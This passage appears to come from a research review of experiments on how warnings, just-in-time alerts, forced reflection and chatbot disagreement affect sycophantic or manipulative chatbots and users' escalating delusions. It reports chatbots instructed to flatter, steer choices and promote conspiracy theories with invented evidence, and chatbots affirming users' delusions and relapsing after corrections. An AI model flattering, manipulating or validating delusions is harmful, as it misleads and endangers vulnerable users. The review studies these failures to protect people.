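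In the second experiment, another group read the general warning and was also told which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue. The extra information added little. The general warning alone reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the fuller version by 3.5, though the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about three points. Under this report's definitions, the general warning is a behaviour warning. It still reduced the shift, so the contrast with Ibrahim and colleagues' result can't be explained simply by saying that intent disclosures work and behaviour warnings don't.

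A warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The stronger version of this notice, which included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the other party, cut persuasion by 28%. It also reduced the share who completely abandoned the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. A vaguer notice, which mentioned bias without specifying a direction and said that AI companies try to correct it, had significantly less effect.

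| Study | What the chatbot argued | Notice | Where it appeared | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | That the user was in the right | Identity disclosure or behaviour warning | Banner throughout | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | For a set policy, whatever the user thought | Identity disclosure | Card, then banner | None; more than about two points ruled out |
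| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | For a set policy, whatever the user thought | Intent disclosure | Card, then banner | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Mostly against the user's view | Behaviour warning, with or without intent disclosure | Text before the chat | Cut by 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Against the user's misconception | Warning of bias against the user's party | Text before the chat | Cut by 28% |

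### Why the results differ

A notice may work only if it tells people something new. This fits the results for identity disclosures well, since almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. It fits Ibrahim and colleagues' behaviour warnings less well, because the banner lowered people's trust in the chatbot, which it would not have done if they had already known that the chatbot might flatter them.

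The format of a notice may also affect how well it works. Every notice that reduced persuasion appeared on its own screen before the chat, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used only a banner, which is easier to ignore. They do not report checking how many people read it, though the fall in trust shows that some did. A prominent card is not enough by itself, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's identity disclosure had one and did not reduce persuasion, even though 97.8% of people remembered it. No experiment has shown the same behaviour warning to one group on a card and to another in a banner, so format could explain some of the difference. All of these notices appeared before the chat or stayed in view throughout, so none flagged a particular misleading reply, as a just-in-time alert would.

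Ibrahim and colleagues offer the subject of the conversation as an explanation. They argue that misinformation concerns a claim about the world, while sycophancy concerns users' view of themselves, which may be harder to discount. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. If this were the main reason, a warning about sycophancy should work in conversations about politics.

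Sycophancy affects political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) report both effects in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Marvel and Ju tested warnings in political discussions with sycophantic chatbots in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026). Ibrahim and colleagues cite that paper as showing that warning labels do not reduce the overconfidence sycophancy causes in these discussions, but they give no figures, so this could be another case of a benefit too small to detect. If the result is as they describe, it counts against the idea that warnings fail only when people are judging themselves, because the topic was political, as in the experiments where warnings worked. The chatbot was agreeable, however, as in the experiment where warnings failed.

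The remaining explanation, the direction of the chatbot's argument, fits the results best. These experiments count it as a success when people resist a persuader and keep the opinion they started with. When the chatbot is sycophantic, however, that opinion may be the problem. Suppose someone starts a chat 70% sure that they were right to leave a friend out of a holiday, and finishes 85% sure because the chatbot agrees with them. A warning that made them ignore the chatbot completely would have left them at 70%, while a candid sister might have got them down to 40% by asking how the friend found out.

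A sycophancy warning is also harder to apply than a warning that a chatbot will argue for a policy, which users can confirm from its first message. Users told that a chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong" have to suspect that they are wrong before the warning seems to concern them. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related point about the third-person effect, the tendency to accept that a bias affects other people but doubt that it affects oneself.

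### Recognising persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Orchinik and Rand, base their notices on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research. It holds that people who recognise an attempt to influence them, and the tactics involved, reinterpret the message and resist it. The intent disclosure had this effect. Compared with people who saw only the identity disclosure, people who saw the intent disclosure agreed more strongly that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported more counterarguing (looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thinking of facts against them). In the chats, 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who saw no notice. Anger barely changed.

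DiGiuseppe and Robison found the same pattern in their transcripts. People who had read the stronger partisan warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had dismissed the chatbot or lost interest. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, warned users also sent slightly more messages than the control group, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0. Designers therefore can't count on a warning to make people leave, although the participants were paid and had to complete a minimum number of rounds. The evidence also doesn't prove that counterarguing caused the resistance, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after people had given their final opinion.

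Trust seems to play a smaller part in a chatbot's influence than one might expect. Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved the chatbot's influence, while general trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning lowered trust in their chatbot without detectably changing its influence. The comparison is loose because the first study measured trust in the technology and the second measured trust in a particular chatbot. Still, a company that measured only trust would have preferred the warning that had no detectable effect on influence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews earlier work on disclosure, describes a similar split, in which labels often change how people rate AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share.

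If counterarguing protects people, they have little protection against a chatbot that agrees with them, because they would have to argue against their own view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data partly support this. The more people supported a policy beforehand, the less they argued with a chatbot that promoted it. The strongest opponents and the strongest supporters differed in how much they argued by about two points on the seven-point scale.

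However, the intent disclosure seems to have increased counterarguing by a similar amount whatever people thought of the policy beforehand. This suggests it might also help people who already agree with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether prior support altered the disclosure's effect on counterarguing and anger, but not its effect on opinions. The data are public, so comparing the effect on supporters' and opponents' opinions would be an easy first check.

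The chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had explicit instructions to side with the user, and none of the banners mentioned them. A new experiment could show people those instructions on a card before the chat, as an intent disclosure for sycophancy. If people still came away just as convinced that they were right, the likely reason would be that the chatbot was pushing them toward a view they already held. Otherwise, the original banners probably failed because of their wording or format. The disclosure would be harder to write for ordinary chatbots, because there may be no such instruction to quote.

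None of these experiments came close to reproducing a delusional spiral. Participants had short conversations and gave their answers straight afterwards, so the results do not show how long any protection lasts. A chatbot that tries to persuade people about politics is also an imperfect model, because in a spiral the chatbot mostly elaborates on what the user already suspects. Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable chatbot is the closer match in that respect, although its users were discussing everyday disputes.

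### Lessons, disclaimers and misplaced doubt

Teaching people about AI does not reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high-school students solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce that reliance. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the text did make students ignore more of the correct advice.

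Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar when they encouraged people to distrust an AI that helped them classify images. Their research centre in Paderborn, TRR 318, reports that this did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. Doubt helps only if people can direct it at the bad advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a better result from a lesson for students using a chatbot in a science task, so what people are taught may matter.

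Training users to counter chatbot sycophancy has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Half then learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence, while the others got general advice on prompting. After the sycophancy training, the chatbot was much less likely to rank a user's mistaken choices in the same positions as the user had. But it repeated just as many of those mistakes overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The training also relies on people asking for criticism, which someone excited by a great discovery may not want to do.

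Some users may even find a disclaimer reassuring. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with and without disclaimers. In open-ended answers, some treated a notice that AI information may be inaccurate as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence. This reaction is plausible, but a few comments are not enough to establish how common it is. The study's main measure is also doubtful, because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer even when there wasn't one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its influence at 3.12 with no disclaimer and 3.26 with one in a banner at the top. People are evidently poor judges of whether a notice has affected them, so asking users whether a warning helped cannot replace comparing them with a control group.

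Misplaced doubt would be a particular problem in a spiral if the chatbot tried to correct the user. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants held mistaken beliefs, and the warning made them more resistant to a chatbot that was telling them the truth. A user who has learned to discount everything a chatbot says could also discount its reality-check prompt.

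## Experiments on alerts and forced reflection during a conversation

The notices in those experiments left users to work out which replies to distrust, whereas a just-in-time alert points to a particular reply. Some designs add cognitive forcing, which requires the user to do something, such as write an answer, before the conversation can continue.

### The AI Watchdog experiment

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts and forced reflection on 150 Americans. Each participant planned a week in Paris with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, then used it to research a work presentation about social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user in ten of its 28 replies by flattering them (which the study calls sycophancy), favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up a topic the user hadn't asked about, or encouraging something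 harmful. After each of these replies, the user chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. In one case, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative.

A separate language model read every exchange. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected type and asked a question about the reply. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type an answer before continuing, although any text was accepted. Two more groups got no alerts but read a briefing on the five types of manipulation beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The control group had no help.

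| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged by users |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert with compulsory answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the plain alert significantly reduced how often people followed the suggestions. Half the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of people who saw plain alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the alert that required an answer would work best.

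### What 30 people per group can show

An experiment with 30 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about d = 0.7 or larger. The intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment halved a chatbot's influence, an effect of only d = 0.25. The plain alert's measured effect was about d = 0.95, or 18 percentage points (interval roughly 8 to 28). The alert probably had some effect, but small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate effects, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

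The evidence that a compulsory answer makes an alert less effective is much weaker. The group that had to answer did 9 points worse than the other alert group, but the interval runs from 1 point better to 20 points worse. It still followed suggestions 9 points less often than the control group, with an interval that only just includes zero. On average, the four groups that got help followed suggestions about 13 points less often than the control group (interval roughly 6 to 20). The experiment therefore provides better evidence that some kind of warning helps than about which kind to choose.

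One scoring rule may also have made the interventions look more effective than they were. People left 18% of the last choices in the two tasks unanswered, and the researchers counted these as refusals. A person who stopped early because they were tired of the dog would have appeared to resist manipulation.

### Resisting manipulation without recognising it

No intervention significantly changed whether people flagged manipulative replies, which was the main preregistered outcome. Four-fifths of participants flagged none. Participants flagged flattery only 4.0% of the time and followed the suggestions that came with it 77.0% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five types of manipulation. Those suggestions may simply have been good ones, and nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments, so the result doesn't establish that flattery is especially powerful.

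People who saw plain alerts flagged about as few replies as the control group, perhaps because they saw little reason to flag a reply that the alert had already marked. But when asked afterwards, they also rated manipulation as no more present than the control group did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues that found the opposite: people correctly identified that an assistant was steering their shopping but still often chose the promoted product. A company that tests only whether users recognise manipulation could therefore reject an effective alert or keep an ineffective one.

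The alert may have made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested. The detector agreed with the script 92% of the time in earlier tests, but only about 80% of the time during the experiment. In the plain-alert group, it triggered the alert for about 13 of the 28 replies. Nearly nine of these were scripted manipulations and four were not, so about one alert in three was a false alarm. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of the replies meant to be neutral, which suggests that most of the extra alerts were mistakes. The published results cover only the steered choices, so they don't show whether people also turned down good suggestions.

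False alarms can do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues on a wearable fact-checker, which helped people tell truth from falsehood but could steer them away from accurate information when it made errors. In a delusional spiral, a false alarm might discredit the only reply that disagreed with the user.

The detector would also need a different target, because it defined sycophancy as "hollow flattery", with examples such as "You're so insightful!" It could miss a chatbot that calmly develops Martin's theory about the porch lights without flattering him. It also assessed each exchange separately, so it was not designed to detect a belief growing stronger over fifty exchanges.

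Choosing a hotel is very different from giving up a cherished belief. The participants had no attachment to either hotel and were never going to stay in one. The experiment measured which hotel they chose, but not how strongly they believed anything.

An alert about manipulation might make matters worse for some users. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) describes overmentalizing, a tendency in psychosis to read too much intention into events. If Martin had this tendency, a warning that the chatbot was manipulating him could lead him to believe it was also part of the conspiracy. However, the paper suggests that previously healthy people who develop delusions with a chatbot may have more ordinary biases, such as confirmation bias.

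### When forced reflection helps

Poonsiriwong and colleagues were surprised that the compulsory answer failed, because cognitive forcing had worked elsewhere. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the technique to fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor may have to run through a checklist or name an alternative before making a diagnosis.

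Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forced reflection with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice but misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs required people to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

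When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% with the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing did not significantly improve results over immediate advice. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they resisted its mistakes best.

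All three designs let people form their own answer before the AI could influence it. The dog's question came after the chatbot had made its suggestion, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues speculate that having to reply led some people to rationalise the choice they were already leaning towards. Asking for the user's view first would not solve this problem in a spiral. If Martin had to write down what he thought before each reply, he would write that his neighbours were signalling. A useful question would have to prompt him to look for other explanations.

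The wording of such a question could matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated the explanation. This gives some support for phrasing reality-check prompts as questions, at least when the person has no stake in the answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in a 2026 study of 373 people by Vejandla and colleagues, three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition, who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing may even increase deference to AI in some cases.

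Buçinca and colleagues also found larger benefits for people high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing improved their choice of a replacement by d = 0.57, compared with a non-significant 0.15 for everyone else. It is hard to say what this implies for spirals, because someone who has spent weeks working out a new theory of physics with a chatbot may enjoy effortful thinking but use it to defend the theory.

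### Reflection among people who hold conspiracy beliefs

Two parts of the first experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) bear on whether reflection weakens a belief that people care about, which experiments on hotels and meals cannot show. The experiment had 1,290 participants who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they found convincing and wrote down the evidence for it, and then a chatbot tried to change their mind.

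Most people rated their certainty after writing down the evidence for their belief, but one group rated it beforehand. If writing had weakened the belief, this group's certainty should have fallen further by the final rating, because the drop would include the effect of writing. Costello and colleagues report that taking the first rating earlier did not substantially alter the effect of the conversation. Writing down one's reasons therefore seems to do little by itself.

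In another version, the chatbot still called the theory false and tried to persuade people, but had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning. Of all the changes the researchers tried, only this one made the conversations much less effective. Discussing a belief seems to matter far less than hearing evidence against it. Neither version asked people to look for flaws in their own reasoning, though, so a question that does might still help.

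### Repeated alerts

The AI Watchdog study took 30 to 40 minutes, while a spiral of escalating beliefs can last for weeks. Mehta and colleagues' classifier flagged 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing delusions. At that rate, showing an alert for every flagged message would produce about 57 alerts in 200 replies.

People respond less and less to a repeated signal, a process called habituation. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021) describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

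Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how habituation to warnings affects behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. The share of dangerous apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its colours, symbols or animation kept changing.

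Someone who talked to a companion chatbot all day would see New York's notice, which appears every three hours, about as often as the students saw their warnings. AI Watchdog also used the same bark every time so that people would learn what it meant. That consistency may speed up habituation over a longer period.

People who get used to one message can also miss a different one that looks like it. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialogue box many times in quick succession. When its content changed, only 14% noticed immediately. Chatbot users could similarly fail to read a serious reality-check prompt if it looked like earlier break reminders.

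After at least a day without warnings, the odds that a student would heed the next one roughly doubled, although this estimate was only just statistically significant. This is a reason to save alerts for the replies that matter most, even if the detector then misses some.

Requiring an answer ensures that people at least respond to an alert. In another computer security experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, briefly blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But people in the AI Watchdog study who had to answer saw nearly 13 alerts on average, and each one paused the conversation until they typed something. The study did not test a single compulsory question at a critical point, which might work quite differently.

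### Interrupting at the right moment

Timing affects whether people respond to an alert. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) had 856 people watch a short video online, summarise it and copy a code to another page. At one of nine moments, a message from the Chrome browser offered to remove unwanted software. People ignored the message 74–87% of the time when it interrupted them, for instance while they were typing, compared with 44–46% between tasks and 22–24% while they were waiting for a page to load or a file to process.

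Jenkins and colleagues counted any click as a response, even on "Dismiss", so these figures measure whether people attended to the message rather than whether they obeyed it. They attribute the results to dual-task interference, in which people have trouble doing two things at once, even when both are simple, so they give less thought to a message that arrives mid-task.

Chatbot conversations have a natural gap of this kind, while the user waits for the next reply. An alert shown then would probably get more attention than one shown while the user was typing an excited response. But a detector cannot judge a reply until the chatbot has written it. A company could hold back a finished, flattering reply for a few seconds and show the alert first.

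## Experiments in which the chatbot disagrees or corrects

An alert comes from outside the conversation, so a user can dismiss it and go on talking to a chatbot that still agrees with them. The chatbot itself could instead dispute the belief and give reasons. Experiments show that this can weaken beliefs people care about, including beliefs that a chatbot has just strengthened. It is less clear whether a chatbot would do this in a real conversation where a user's beliefs are escalating, or whether the user would accept the correction.

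### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the founding experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024). About 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. According to *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*, a news summary for psychiatrists, the drop held two months later.

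The result was surprising given the earlier view, described by an MIT professor in Walsh's *MIT study*, that people ignore evidence against conspiracy theories because the theories meet a psychological need. Follow-up experiments suggest that the evidence accounts for most of the effect. In *Just the Facts*, the conversations lost most of their effect only when the chatbot had to argue without evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in a follow-up in *PNAS Nexus*, found that the conversations still worked when people thought the AI was human. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people seeing the chatbot as an impartial machine, which matters for users who have come to see theirs as a person.

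### Undoing a belief that a chatbot has just strengthened

In the 2024 experiment, the chatbot corrected theories that people had acquired elsewhere. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a spiral, because a chatbot strengthened the belief first. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

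| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it promoted the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information and had to confirm that they understood. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the transcript of the first conversation and the instructions the chatbot had followed in it, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first two experiments, belief fell by 19.2 and 15.4 points, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where people had started. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour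 began at 49, rose to 99 after talking to the chatbot, and fell to 10 after the correction.

This is the closest any experiment has come to reversing a spiral, and it worked. Starting a new chat loses the evidence that something went wrong. Here the second chatbot read the old conversation to check it, without having to continue it, which suggests a way to start a new chat and keep that evidence.

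However, everyone who heard the case for a theory also got the correction, so the experiments can't show how much of the fall in belief came from the notice, from the rebuttals, or would have happened anyway. The correction also left people more convinced than a debunking conversation did. People who heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 and 13 points below where they started, and the corrected groups ended roughly 6 and 10 points higher than that. People may have kept believing some of the false case, or rebutting particular claims may do less than arguing against the whole theory.

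The new belief was also only minutes old, and the last rating came immediately after the correction. In a spiral, a person holds a belief strongly and a chatbot has supported it for weeks. No experiment has combined strong conviction with chatbot support, since the 2024 experiment included only the first and these experiments only the second.

The fourth experiment also asked people, before and after the conversation, to write an imaginary social-media post about the theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations in which the chatbot argued for the theory changed belief about as much but had much less effect on posting. This difference remained among people whose belief had not moved in the direction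 the chatbot argued. Disagreement might therefore make someone more cautious about announcing a discovery they still believe in, though the experiment measured only stated intentions and nobody published the posts.

### Limiting the chatbot to true arguments

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot then raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction, and was still about as good at reducing belief.

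The chatbot did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Where the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the earlier experiments, even though the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, as the factual bot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The comparison with the earlier experiments was not randomised, since the participants came from separate samples and were about eleven years younger on average.

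In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a theory but argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the same instruction in 88–97% of conversations. Developers can evidently build a chatbot that resists promoting falsehoods, but most leading chatbots did not do so at the time of the study.

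### Contradiction and balanced evidence

A chatbot could also stop choosing evidence to suit the user, without arguing. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, 29.5% of people shown randomly chosen examples found the hidden rule, compared with 5.9% of people who used the default chatbot. Another group used a chatbot that contradicted their guesses by picking sequences that fit the rule but not the guess. This group's confidence fell by 20.6 points, and 14.1% found the rule.

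Contradiction was therefore better than the default but about 15 points worse than a fair sample (interval roughly 4 to 27), probably because each contradiction targets only the guess just made. Someone who guesses "increases by two" might see 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still fits "increasing even numbers". A random sequence can rule out several wrong guesses at once, including ones the person has not yet put into words. People in a spiral may likewise hold several related beliefs, so refuting one could leave the others intact.

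In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that even a sycophantic chatbot can moderate people's choices. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of a $3 endowment to give to a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They said which way they were leaning and then made their choice. Before some choices, they discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes.

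The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. When the chatbot had instructions to be more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and the gap barely narrowed but still did not widen.

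These findings are compatible with the harm that other experiments attribute to sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than a candid one without being worse than no adviser. The ordinary chatbot also raised many opposing considerations, whereas the default chatbot in the number puzzle seems to have shown people little that conflicted with their guess. Contrary material may protect people when it reaches them, but very little of it reaches them in a spiral.

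In these conversations, choices moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts, but not when it asked more questions or the chat lasted longer. Flattery and validation did not seem to make criticism easier to accept. These are correlations, so they don't establish what a chatbot designed to ask careful questions could achieve. The decisions were also brief and mostly impersonal, and a slight preference about how to split $3 is very different from a conviction that keeps someone awake at night.

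### Disagreeing deep into a long conversation

Most of the chatbots that successfully corrected people had been instructed to do so and were at the start of a conversation. In conversations where harmful beliefs escalate, the chatbot has usually been agreeing for hundreds of messages. Researchers have tested what chatbots write at that stage, using real transcripts or simulated users. These tests measure only the chatbot's replies, so they cannot show what a user would believe after reading them.

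DelusionEval has the most realistic material, because Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts from real spirals to newer chatbots. It contains 677 conversation histories, 589 of them unique. The chatbot under test replied to each user message, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed a given behaviour. The test then continued from the original transcript, so a firm reply could not change the conversation.

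| Chatbot | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies discouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of excerpts. The second covers conversations in which the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. Not every reply in those conversations needed to discourage self-harm, so the ideal score in that column is probably below 100%.

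The chatbots differed widely, and newer or bigger models were not always better. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, seldom endorsed delusions but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. A company that counted only endorsements would miss cases in which a chatbot neither agrees nor steps in.

The improvement over the original transcripts is partly an artefact. Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the excerpts were replayed. The original product may also have had memory or hidden instructions that the replay lacked. Because the judging model matched human raters on only about 78% of messages, small differences between chatbots mean little.

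Chatbots look better in tests of simple facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on false statements, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, though some switched back and forth. A delusion rarely has such an obvious answer, and the person who holds it is usually distressed and has a story to go with it.

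Instructions to disagree can wear off. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told chatbots partway through simulated conversations to be honest, or that their engagement had made the user more confident. Both messages led the chatbots to disagree openly, but within a few turns, once the simulated user had returned to the original theme, they were affirming it again. When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the chatbot criticised them correctly, so it had the knowledge it needed. Luthra suspects that the chatbot's own earlier replies lead it to resume affirming the claims, which would fit Mehta and colleagues' finding about a chatbot's influence on itself. The tests were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If the pattern holds, a chatbot would need a renewed instruction every few turns, and users would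 see it object and then relent, which they might take to mean they had persuaded it.

More specific instructions may do better. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models, matching distressed, deluded users with users who were only distressed. The models recognised distress equally well in both groups, but did not reliably intervene when they recognised it. The researchers suggest that every premise a chatbot leaves unchallenged makes it harder for it to object later. Having the models assess the user's state, with explicit guidance on delusions, reduced both their confirmation of delusions and their help with harmful requests.

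A general instruction not to be sycophantic is less effective. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated a wrong belief along with their question. The instruction reduced the rate at which right answers turned into wrong ones by at most 6.5 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it also led two of the three models to change about a fifth of their correct answers to expressions of uncertainty, which someone with an escalating harmful belief may take as permission to continue.

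In *Ask don't tell* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that chatbots were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and that sycophancy increased when the user sounded more certain. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This method could suit spirals, where people tend to state their beliefs as fact. If Martin writes that his neighbours are signalling with their porch lights, the model would first rephrase this as a question about whether they are.

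### Whether contradiction entrenches a delusion

Morrin warns that challenging a delusion can provoke defensiveness and distrust, a common view among clinicians. Aquilina and colleagues summarise the clinical guidance as "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging the person's distress without endorsing the belief. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) turns similar advice into marking criteria for chatbots. Two of the criteria are whether a reply validates the delusion and whether it calls the user or the belief paranoid or delusional. Saying "you sound scared" counts as neither. These two criteria don't specify how firmly a chatbot should say that the belief is false.

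In the experiments on conspiracy theories, open disagreement lowered belief on average, and participants were no more likely to drop out when the chatbot argued against their theory than when it argued for it. But the participants were paid volunteers, and they found the agreeable chatbot more collaborative (d = 0.42 in the first experiment) and rated its arguments as stronger. An ordinary user who dislikes being contradicted can close the chat and open a more agreeable one.

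Facts may also be harder to find for a private delusion than for a public conspiracy theory. A chatbot can draw on a large literature about the moon landing and can check a claimed mathematical discovery, but it has no information about Martin's neighbours. It can point out that the evidence is weak or suggest other explanations, which Martin may already have rejected.

In cognitive therapy for psychosis, the therapist instead asks how the person arrived at the belief and what else might explain the same events, and the two of them agree on a way to test the belief. Martin might write down when the lights come on each evening for a week and see whether the times follow the sunset. He would then have gathered evidence himself about what was worrying him.

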